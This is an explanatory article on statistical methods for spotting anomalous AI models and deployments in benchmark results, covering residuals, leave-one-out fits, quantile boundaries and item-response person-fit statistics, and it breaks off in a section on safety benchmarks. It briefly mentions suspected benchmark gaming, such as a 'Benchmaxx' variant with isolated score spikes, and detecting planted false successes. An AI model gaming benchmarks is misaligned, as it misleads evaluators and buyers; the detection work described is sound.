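# Identifying Anomalous Models and Deployments in Aggregate AI Evaluation Results

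## What counts as an anomalous model or deployment

Organisations evaluate AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and collect the results in tables that can cover hundreds of models. Most results follow a pattern. Newer models tend to beat older ones, and a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. An anomaly, or outlier, is a model or deployment whose result differs from its expected value by more than the stated error. Anomalies occur in capability results, such as maths and coding scores, and in safety results, such as how often a model carries out a harmful request.

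An invented table shows what the definition involves. The figures are percentages of tasks that each model got right.

| Model | Science questions | School maths | Coding | Hard maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 52 | 24 | 2 |
| B | 49 | 63 | 35 | 5 |
| C | 61 | 74 | 47 | 11 |
| D | 72 | 84 | 38 | 19 |
| E | 81 | 91 | 69 | 30 |

Model D's coding score of 38 looks wrong because the other coding scores rise steadily from row to row, which leads a reader to expect about 58. A score of 38 is not unusual in itself. Models A and B score lower on coding, Model D scores lower on hard maths, and Model A's 38 on science questions doesn't stand out. Without Models C and E in the table, Model D's 38 wouldn't stand out either, because it would follow 24 and 35.

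Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks and collects results, lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and at 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. The 59-point gap reflects the difficulty of the two tests and gives no reason to suspect the model. NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an outlier as an observation that lies an abnormal distance from the others. According to the page, this definition leaves the analyst to decide what is abnormal, and the analyst should characterise the normal observations before singling out any others.

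### Models, deployments and residuals

A model is the trained system, and a deployment is that model as served, with its provider, settings, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's words). Evaluators always test a deployment, even when the rows of the results table have model names.

The harness is the software, prompts, tools and scoring rules that evaluators use to run a test, and it can change a score considerably. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, switching the scaffold (the part of the harness that supplies tools and runs the model as an agent) changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

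The panel is the set of models an analyst includes. The trend is the fitted relation that gives each model an expected score, and the residual is the observed score minus the expected score. Model D's coding result has a residual of 38 − 58 = −20 points.

Whether a residual of −20 is an anomaly depends on the error. GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test, has only 198 questions. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on it with different prompts and sampling settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of questions alone. That could explain a residual of −5 but is unlikely to explain one of −20. However, the expected value of 58 also has some error, because it is based on four other models.

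### Why scores have an expected value at all

A model's coding score can be out of line with its science score only if benchmarks tend to rank models in similar orders. In practice, the rankings agree fairly well. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks pair by pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. A shorter Epoch AI account, which counts 15 benchmarks, gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So results outside coding predict a coding result nearly as well as other coding results do.

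Because of this agreement, Epoch publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score per model. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The 0.73 figure probably overstates how closely benchmarks agree on models of the same generation. Some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models, and Epoch AI notes that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. METR's time-horizon measure, which tracks how long a task models can complete, covers systems from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, whose order is much less settled. An analyst comparing only this year's leading models therefore has less reason to expect benchmarks to agree, and should be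 slower to call a result anomalous when they don't.

### Three kinds of trend

Analysts fit trends against different things, and the same model can sit on one trend and far off another.

The simplest trend relates scores to release date or to training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices with its own capability measure, found a rank correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that benchmark scores follow a roughly S-shaped curve against both compute and time.

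A high score is not in itself an outlier if it fits the trend over time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its ECI of 162.5 was the highest in Epoch's data. But a trend line that starts at GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and rises 14 points a year reaches 161.7 by the release date. That is less than a point below Claude Fable 5's score and well inside the score's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Given this trend, a new leading model that showed no improvement over its predecessors would have needed an explanation.

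The line also describes only the best models at each date. GPT-5.5 Instant, which its name suggests is a variant for quick answers, came out 12 days after GPT-5.5 and scored 143.6, compared with 158.7 for GPT-5.5. That gap is about a year's progress, but it is unsurprising because OpenAI sells lighter models as well as its strongest one. To judge whether GPT-5.5 Instant is anomalous, an analyst needs to compare it with other lighter models.

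Comparing a model's score on one benchmark with the score expected from its general capability removes much of this difficulty, because weaker models are expected to score lower. Epoch AI plots a curve for each benchmark showing the expected score at any ECI value. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the index, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and then compared predicted with actual scores. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They take these differences as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. Their caution seems right, because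 the pattern was picked out after the fact from 38 benchmarks.

Evaluators can also compare safety scores with capability, but they first need to check whether the two are correlated across models. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. Later results are more mixed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe behavior in recorded agent runs. Its headline score had a rank correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless runs that a model correctly labeled harmless, computed from the same answers, had a correlation of only +0.16. A model with an unremarkable MMLU score and a poor R-Judge headline score therefore departs from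 a real trend, but its MMLU score gives little basis for calling a poor result on harmless runs anomalous.

Small panels of models can also produce spurious trends. In the same study, R-Judge and a second safety benchmark appeared to trade off across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Departing from the seven-model trend would therefore not have been evidence that a model was anomalous.

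In tests of phone-use agents, which operate a phone's apps for the user, one model was ordinary on capability but low on safety. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) scored eight models on everyday phone tasks and on how often they chose the safe action at a risky moment, counting only the cases where they took a relevant action. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 were almost level on everyday tasks, at 53.0% and 52.8%, but they chose the safe action 88.0% and 31.4% of the time. The correlation between the two measures was 0.239, so capability accounted for about 6% of the variation in safe choices. That trend is too weak to show that MobileAgent 3.5 is an outlier. It may well be unusual, but the evidence for that has to come from comparing its safety score with the spread of the other seven models' scores.

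*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark built on human-rights scenarios, found a similar lack of connection between capability and harm avoidance among 15 models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on average harm avoidance.

### One score, many scores, one deployment

Model D shows the simplest kind of anomaly, a single odd score in an otherwise normal row. Summary figures hide such cases. Model D averages 53 over the four tests, between Model C's 48 and Model E's 68, so an index built from the averages would rank it second out of five, the same rank it holds on every test except coding. The more tests an index combines, the less one bad result will show in it.

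Other models are anomalous across many tests. Their residuals may follow a pattern by subject, as with a model Epoch AI describes whose maths results fit an ECI of 160 while weaker results elsewhere hold its general score at 155. In other cases, the general score itself is unusual. Yi-34B and DeepSeek Coder 33B are open models of similar size with the same release date in Epoch AI's data, 2 November 2023, but Yi-34B has an ECI of 117.0 and DeepSeek Coder has 95.6, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores while being very capable in their own field. That probably explains the low score of DeepSeek Coder, which was built for code, though the index alone cannot confirm it.

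A deployment can also be anomalous because it differs from other deployments of the same model. Those deployments supply the expected value, so no capability trend is needed. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) asks whether a hosted service behaves like a trusted reference deployment under a stated configuration. This question comes up most often with open-weight models, which any company may download and serve. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) discussed a comparison in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times with each provider on a 2025 mathematics competition. Six providers had a median score of 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure had 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of open models, had 36.7%. A Microsoft employee traced the Azure result to old serving software that ignored the requested reasoning effort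 and ran everything at medium. After the fix, Azure also scored 93.3%.

How anomalous a deployment looks depends on which others it is compared with. *Token Arena* (2026) examined 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120b. Six of them ran it at lower numerical precision, which saves money. Compared with the full-precision reference, these six scored 5.5 points lower on one maths test and 9 points lower on another. Someone who knew only the providers' names might see six anomalies, while someone who knew the precision would see two groups of services, each scoring normally for its precision.

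Chat products raise the same issue. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, once through the API (the programming interface that most evaluators use) and once through the chat website. The API scored 3.4 points higher on average, and every system showed a gap, from 1.9 to 4.6 points. A chatbot score three points below the model's published score is therefore normal. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower in chat on a test of sycophancy (siding with the user regardless of the facts), which does need explaining. The website and the API may have been serving different versions of the model, but outsiders cannot check this.

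### Four readings of a residual

A residual such as Model D's −20 can have four explanations. The trend may be missing a dimension because coding needs some ability that the other tests do not, and Model D lacks it. The measurement may be faulty, for instance because the harness cut the model's answers short or because the other models had seen the coding questions in training. The model may be a genuine exception worth studying in depth, a practice social scientists call deviant case analysis. Or the residual may be noise, in which case a second run would probably score closer to 58 because of regression to the mean.

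Evaluators must choose between these interpretations before deciding whether to publish the 38, repeat the test or drop the row. NIST advises trying to understand why an outlier appeared, and whether similar values are likely to recur, before removing it. Developers need to know whether to retrain a model or repair the software that serves it, and in the Azure case retraining would have been wasted effort.

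Buyers also depend on the choice, though they usually don't see it being made. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guideline in January 2026, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. In the chatbot audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.4% on a test of commonsense reasoning through the API, compared with 87.3% for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. On the website, Sonnet scored 88.3% and Haiku 89.0%. A firm that bought chat subscriptions because of the API result would have paid extra for an advantage its staff might never see. The stakes are higher for regulators when the score concerns safety. Haiku did better on sycophancy through the API than on the website, so a regulator who accepted the API result for the public chatbot would have thought the product safer than the audit found.

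## Finding outliers in tables of benchmark scores

Model D's expected coding score of 58 came from reading down a column with no gaps, but real tables are mostly empty. The table that Ho and colleagues used covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and its 1,324 scores fill less than a fifth of the 6,802 cells. Evaluators tend to test models on benchmarks from the same period, which leaves many pairs of models with few or no tests in common. To get an expected score for every filled cell, an analyst has to fit a single equation to the whole table.

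### One equation for the whole table

The equation that Ho and colleagues fit is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, a single number, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Ho and colleagues chose the S-shape because they expect scores to rise roughly in line with capability, except where a benchmark is much too hard or much too easy for a model.

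The slope α sets how fast the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the current version of the ECI, compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. As ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. An error in the capability estimate therefore distorts residuals more on steep benchmarks. If an analyst rates a model 5 ECI points too high, its residual will be about 10 percentage points too low on WeirdML but more than 20 percentage points too low on ARC-AGI.

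To fit the equation, Ho and colleagues start with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusts all the values together to minimize the sum of the squared residuals plus a small penalty on large values. This takes a few seconds. They exclude any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The scores depend only on α(C − D), so the data do not determine the scale's zero point or units. Adding 5 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every α while halving every C and D. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale with an anchor benchmark, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate: 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes. The choice of anchor changes the units of C but has almost no effect on the residuals, and the estimated capabilities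 moved very little when the team tried other anchors.

In the published index, Epoch AI now makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to one, then sets the scale using two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It also uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model and estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark.

### What the residuals look like

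Subtracting the predicted score, σ(α(C − D)), from each actual score gives the residuals. The equation predicts scores better on benchmarks with more data, accounting for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, compared with 71% on those with more than 25.

Ho and colleagues noticed a pattern by developer: Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini models did so on GeoBench. This fits a separate analysis they cite, which found a second component of ability in much the same data. However, GeoBench is one of the few benchmarks where the equation predicts poorly for models in general, so a 15-point miss there is weaker evidence about any one model than the same miss on a benchmark where the equation fits well.

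A single residual is noisy, so it helps to average several from the same domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does something similar. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one domain, such as maths or software engineering. The gap between the domain value and the general value summarises the model's residuals in that domain, in ECI points. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks to publish a domain value, so some values may still be noisy. It also warns that a model's ECI can shift slightly when new results arrive, even if the model's own scores have not changed. Residuals shift too, so anyone who reports an anomaly should record which version of the table they used.

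Models with few scores are a common source of false alarms. When Ho and colleagues lowered the minimum number of benchmarks per model, more models had estimated capabilities well above or below expectations. The table holds only about seven scores per model on average. One unusual score makes up roughly a quarter of the evidence about a model with four scores, compared with about 5% for a model with twenty. An analyst who scans the list of capabilities for unusual values will therefore find many models with few scores.

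Scanning the score residuals instead has the opposite problem. When a model has few scores, an anomalous score shifts the estimate of the model's capability C towards it, which shrinks that score's residual. The anomaly then appears as a slightly wrong capability estimate and several small residuals, none of which stands out.

Analysts often turn a residual into a probability by assuming that residuals follow a normal distribution. When Ho and colleagues tested that assumption, the Shapiro–Wilk, Anderson–Darling and Jarque–Bera tests rejected normality, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not (p ≈ 0.81). They ran the tests to justify simulated noise in capability over time, so these residuals are probably departures from the capability trend, not from predicted scores.

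The tests may disagree because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is most sensitive to differences in the middle of a distribution, while the other three are more sensitive to its tails. Residuals that look normal in the middle but include too many extreme values would produce this result. Outlier detection depends on the tails, so the three rejections should probably count for more. Under a normal distribution, about 1 residual in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean, and analysts should expect a higher proportion in benchmark data even if every result is sound.

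### Model M's first result

An invented model, M, has a capability of 2.2 on the scale that Ho and colleagues use. On a benchmark with a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1.8, its expected score is σ(1.5 × (2.2 − 1.8)) = σ(0.6), or 64.6%. Model M scores 78% on the benchmark's 200 questions, a residual of +13.4 points.

This is a large gap in capability. Model M's capability of 2.2 is about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which is 2.22. To have an expected score of 78%, it would need a capability of 2.64, about the same as GPT-5's. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so on this one test Model M performs like a model almost ten months of frontier progress ahead of it.

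Whether the result is an anomaly depends on which error we compare the residual with. Suppose first that Model M's true success rate on questions of this kind is 64.6%, and it scored higher because the sample happened to favor it. Sampling 200 questions gives a standard error of √(0.646 × 0.354 / 200), or 3.4 points. The residual is about 4 times that, and chance would produce one that large less than once in 10,000 tests.

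Model M's residual can also be compared with the equation's usual errors. Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098 from ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the scores into ten parts and predict each part from a fit to the other nine. The square root is 0.099, so a typical error is about 10 points, and Model M's residual is only about 1.4 times that. If the errors were normally distributed, about 18% of all scores, or some 230 of the 1,324 in the table, would be at least this far from their predictions.

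Both calculations are correct. The first shows that Model M would almost certainly still beat 64.6% on a fresh set of similar questions, and the second shows that it isn't rare for a model to miss its predicted score by 13 points. Such misses happen because a single capability number leaves out factors such as specialised training, differences in harness between data sources and exposure to the questions. On a 200-question test, luck with the questions would account for only about 12% of the equation's squared error. A 2,000-question test would cut the standard error from the choice of questions from 3.4 points to 1.1, but would hardly change the equation's typical error.

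So Model M really is better at this benchmark than its general capability implies, but many models really are better or worse than expected on some benchmark. Calling the 78% "four standard errors above trend" without specifying which error will mislead most readers. An evaluator needs the first number to decide whether to rerun the test on new questions, and the second to decide whether to investigate Model M ahead of the other 178 models.

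The 10-point figure is an average over 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's current method gives each benchmark its own noise level σ_b and sets the standard deviation at 2σ_b√(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected score, so the noise shrinks near 0% and 100%. If the benchmark in the example had a noise level of 10 points, Model M's residual would again be 1.4 standard deviations. If the noise level were 4 points, the residual would be 3.5 standard deviations, and Model M would look like a serious outlier. An analyst should check how well the equation predicts other models' scores on the same benchmark before drawing conclusions from the pooled figure.

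### Leaving the suspect out of the fit

The comparison also assumes that the 64.6% came from a fit that excluded the 78%. An analyst who includes the odd model when fitting the trend will underestimate how odd it is.

Model D from the earlier table shows how much this matters. The table below uses a straight line to predict the coding scores of Models A to E from their science scores.

| Model | Residual from line through all five | Leverage | Residual from line through the other four | Studentised residual | Cook's distance |
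|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.61 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.31 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| C | 3.7 | 0.20 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| D | −14.5 | 0.32 | −21.2 | −28.0 | 0.69 |
| E | 9.0 | 0.56 | 20.6 | 1.7 | 1.17 |

When the fit includes all five models, the line predicts 52 for Model D, and the residual is only −14.5 because Model D's own low score pulls the line down. A line fitted to the other four models predicts 59, close to the 58 one would guess by eye, and the residual grows to −21.2.

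The size of this effect is called leverage, the amount by which a model's predicted score rises when its observed score rises by one point. Model D's leverage of 0.32 means that nearly a third of any error in its score passes into its own prediction. Models at either end of the range, such as A and E, have more leverage than those in the middle. The leave-one-out residual equals the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage, so the analyst can calculate it without refitting the line. For Model D, it is −14.5 / 0.68 = −21.2.

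A studentised residual is the leave-one-out residual divided by its standard error, which is also estimated from the other models. Model D's value is −28. It is this large because the invented scores of the other four models fall within a point of a straight line. With so few models, an analyst should compare the value with a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which gives a probability of about 1 in 800. A simpler version, often called the standardised residual, takes the error from the line through all five models and gives −1.7. With five models and a straight line, this version can never exceed 1.73 in either direction, so an analyst using the customary cutoff of 2 could not flag any model.

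Studentising also distinguishes Model E from Model D, which the leave-one-out residuals don't do clearly. Model E misses the line through the other four models by 20.6 points, almost as much as Model D does. But those four include Model D, and they are so scattered around the line that 20.6 points is only 1.7 standard errors. When Model D is left out instead, the other four lie almost exactly on a line.

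Cook's distance measures how far all the predictions move when the analyst removes one model, relative to the error in the fit. A common rule of thumb is to look closely at any value above 1. Here Model E has the highest value, 1.17, followed by Model D at 0.69. Model E's score is ordinary for its science result, but as the top model it has a lot of leverage, and without it Model D would flatten the line. Cook's distance therefore identifies the models on which the trend depends, which need not be the ones that depart from it. In benchmark tables, the trend will often depend on the newest and strongest models.

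Leaving out one model at a time can fail when there are two outliers. Suppose the table gains a Model F, with 76 on science and 40 on coding. It has the same weakness as Model D, perhaps because the same developer made both. When the analyst removes only Model D, Model F still pulls the fitted line down, and Model D's studentised residual shrinks from −28 to −1.1. Model F's is −1.3. Statisticians call this masking. The analyst has to remove both models to see that they are 21 and 23 points below the trend. Developers release models in families and reuse training data, so anomalies are likely to come in groups, and it is sensible to remove a whole family at a time.

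In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) give some experimental support for judging suspects against a fit that excludes their data. They fitted a similar equation to 18 leading models' results on individual questions, then planted false successes by changing between 0.5% and 5% of the results. For the benchmark questions, they changed wrong answers to right ones where weak models had failed hard items. They searched for the planted results using residuals from a fit to the original data and, separately, from a fit to the altered data. With the original fit, a planted success on a benchmark question had a larger residual than a randomly chosen genuine result more than 99.5% of the time. The altered fit did better than chance but worse than the original fit, because the false successes had shifted the estimates of ability and difficulty.

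The test favoured the clean fit. Li and colleagues planted the least plausible successes available, and their clean fit had already included the true answers to the questions they altered. An evaluator with a new model has no such record of its true answers. It still seems sound practice to keep a fit from checked data and compare new models with it before adding them to the table.

The same effect appears in the large table that Ho and colleagues used. In a linear fit, the average leverage is the number of estimated values divided by the number of scores. Here that is 253 divided by 1,324, or about 0.19, which is high for a table of this size. The paper also reports the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit, which implies a mean squared error of about 0.005 on the scores used for fitting. This corresponds to a typical miss of 7 points, compared with 10 points in cross-validation.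 Dividing Model M's 13.4 by 7 would give 1.9, which looks close to significant, but the 7 applies only to models whose own scores were included in the fit.

Outliers are most difficult to detect on hard new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that few models do well on these benchmarks, so most scores fall on the flat part of the curve and provide little information about difficulty. If only one model has scored more than a few percent, that score largely determines the benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope, so its residual will be close to zero even if the score is badly wrong.

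### Robust fits and boundaries

Leaving models out works well when the analyst already suspects particular models. Otherwise the analyst has to search through combinations, and a table of 179 models has 15,931 pairs and far more groups of three or four. Robust regression avoids this search by making the fit less sensitive to large residuals. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of squared residuals, so a miss of 20 points counts 400 times as much as a miss of 1. Least-absolute regression, one of the oldest robust methods, minimises the sum of absolute residuals, so the same miss counts only 20 times as much.

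For the six-model table with both D and F, the least-absolute line passes exactly through Models A, B and C. It gives residuals of −20 for Model D and −22 for Model F, without anyone having to flag them first. But a third model with the same weakness could make the weak models the majority at the top of the range, and the line would then follow them. The method also doesn't protect against a model with an extreme predictor score, such as one whose science score is wrong.

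A least-absolute line has about half of the scores above it and half below. Quantile regression generalises this to other proportions. The analyst chooses a share τ, and the fitted curve has about that share of the scores below it. The fit minimises the pinball loss, which weights errors differently in the two directions. A score r points above the curve adds τ × r to the loss, and one r points below adds (1 − τ) × r. With τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and the result is the least-absolute line. With τ = 0.98, a score above the curve adds 49 times as much as one equally far below, so the fitted curve is high enough that only about 2% of the scores lie above it.

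*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this 0.98 curve, which it calls a capability boundary, to estimate how high a model can score with a given amount of training compute. The data come mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open-weight models that closed in March 2025. They cover about 5,000 existing results and about 2,400 models tested for the paper. The horizontal axis is the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage that produces a base model. Developers and hobbyists then train the base model further in many ways. More than 600 of the leaderboard models derive from Llama 3 8B alone, so they all have the same compute value, but their scores vary widely.

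An average trend is of little use for data like these because it depends on how many weak variants people happened to upload. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated data, a least-squares curve falls well below the true limit, while the 0.98 curve follows that limit closely.

Using the single best score at each level of compute would be simpler, but the best score is exactly where outliers do the most damage. One variant of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 48% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The next-best variants of the same base model reached 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not try to establish the cause, though the model's name, which begins with "Benchmaxx", is suggestive. They argue that a real improvement in method usually spreads to several independent variants, while an isolated spike may reflect overfitting or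 leaked questions. (Both they and Ho's team also use their fits to test for benchmark gaming or contamination, a subject for the section on faulty measurement.)

The best score also tends to rise as people test more models, even if the models are no better. The 98th percentile doesn't have this problem, and an analyst can check it against later data by counting how many new models exceed it.

Zhang and colleagues made that check by dividing the leaderboard into four periods up to March 2025, fitting a boundary to each of the first three, and testing it on the next. They compared an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute with three alternatives. Each boundary was intended to have 98% of models below it. Among new models, the share below the S-shaped curve differed from that target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve, 2.8 for separate values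 at each level of compute, and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. The flexible methods fitted the original period as well as the S-shaped curve or slightly better, but their extra flexibility did not help on new models.

On four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which test reasoning and knowledge), the error stayed within 2 points from each period to the next. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, but 2 points is a loose standard when only 2% of models are supposed to be above the boundary. An error of that size could mean that 4% of new models exceed it, twice as many as intended, or that none do. The difference is important for outlier detection because the models above the boundary are the ones under suspicion.

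Mathematics is the clear exception. On the MATH problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, more new models than intended exceeded the earliest boundary. Among the 2,400 additional models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, the old boundaries still held on most tasks, but some models surpassed the one for mathematics, mainly at the high-compute end. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary on MATH for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, although some of that may reflect longer training at the same size.

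A maths score above last year's boundary is therefore weak evidence that a model is unusual. For example, the estimated boundary on MATH is 54% for a model pre-trained with 10^24 operations. An evaluator who finds a model with that much compute scoring 70% should first check whether other recent models have done the same, and refit the boundary if they have.

Even a current boundary leaves about 2% of models above it by design, or around 100 in a table of 5,000, so how far a model is above the line is more informative than whether it is above it. The method also needs a large panel, because the 98th percentile of 18 models is effectively the best score. It needs a compute figure for every model too, which many closed-model developers don't publish. Finally, a boundary at 0.98 is almost no help in finding unexpectedly low scores. Model D is 20 points below what its other results imply, but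 the method wouldn't distinguish it from the other models under the line.

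## Finding unusual answer patterns and changed deployments

Model M answered 156 of its 200 questions correctly, about 27 more than its general capability implies. A second model could get the same score but differ from Model M on up to 88 questions, since each could get a different 44 wrong. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs the individual answers and a way to calculate how probable each pattern of answers is.

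### The probability of a pattern

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, provides this. In its two-parameter version, the probability that model m passes question j is:

P = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j))

This is the benchmark equation from the previous section with a question in place of a benchmark. θ_m is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is the slope, known in IRT as the question's discrimination.

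Suppose that, under the fitted equation, a model's probabilities of passing five questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its expected total is 2.7, so a total of 3 is unremarkable. The probability of passing the three easiest questions and failing the other two is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.27. The probability of passing the three hardest and failing the two easiest is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.00036. Both patterns total 3, but the first is about 750 times as likely.

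Person-fit statistics put such comparisons on a common scale. One of the most popular, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood l, the logarithm of the pattern's probability. With x = 1 for a pass and x = 0 for a fail, and each sum running over all the questions:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

E(l) = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

Var(l) = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

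For the five questions, the expected value E(l) is −2.43 and the variance is 1.37, so the standard deviation is 1.17. Passing the three easiest gives l = −1.30 and l_z = 0.97. Passing the three hardest gives l = −7.93 and l_z = −4.70. A strongly negative l_z means the answers don't fit the model's estimated ability, even if the total score does.

*Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) gives an equivalent form of the numerator in which each question contributes (x − P) ln(P / (1 − P)). In the improbable pattern, failing the easiest question and passing the hardest contribute −1.98 each, while passing the question with a probability of 0.6 contributes only +0.16. Questions near the model's level therefore hardly affect l_z, so a test with mostly such questions provides little information about person-fit.

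A normal table gives badly wrong probabilities for l_z on a short test. With these five questions, the highest possible value is 0.97, and a value of −4.7 or lower has a probability of about 1 in 1,700, not the 1 in 770,000 that a normal table gives.

A longer test fixes that problem but leaves another. The analyst doesn't know the model's true ability and has to estimate it from the same answers, so an odd pattern partly shapes its own expected value, much as Model D's low score pulled down the line in the previous section. As a result, l_z varies less than a normal table assumes, even on long tests, and the usual cutoffs flag too few test-takers. Sinharay re-derives a correction that the statistician Tom Snijders published in 2001. It replaces Var(l) with:

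Var(l) − [Σ P′ ln(P / (1 − P))]² / I

P′ is the rate at which P rises with ability, and I is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the answers determine the ability. If the five questions discriminate equally, the correction removes less than 2% of the variance, because the contributions of the easy and hard questions nearly cancel. On a long test where a model's pass probabilities all lie between 0.8 and 0.95, it removes more than 90%. Safety benchmarks contain many questions that nearly every model passes, so an analyst using uncorrected l_z with a normal cutoff on such a test would flag almost nothing.

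### Applying IRT to safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues used these methods on eight safety benchmarks and 192 chat models. They collected one answer from each model to each question through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosting companies. They then removed questions with no usable variation between models, leaving 5,067 of the original 5,255.

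On most of the benchmarks, a model passes by refusing a harmful request. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests only look harmful, it passes by answering, and on TruthfulQA it passes by telling the truth.

Exam designers usually have thousands of test-takers, but here each question had at most 192 answers from which to estimate its difficulty and discrimination. If every model above a certain ability happens to pass a question and every other model fails it, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore regularised the fit by adding prior distributions that pull extreme values towards ordinary ones.

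To check the effect, they split the models into random halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 most discriminating questions from the first. Without the priors, these questions kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. With the priors, they kept 68% and 76%, so about a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination still did not carry over to other models.

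The researchers next gave each model one ability estimate per benchmark and looked for a few underlying factors that could explain how the eight estimates correlate. They used the 134 models with a valid score on every question. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors for what the benchmarks in each had in common:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, all of which reward refusals, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end. Ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, and both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard.
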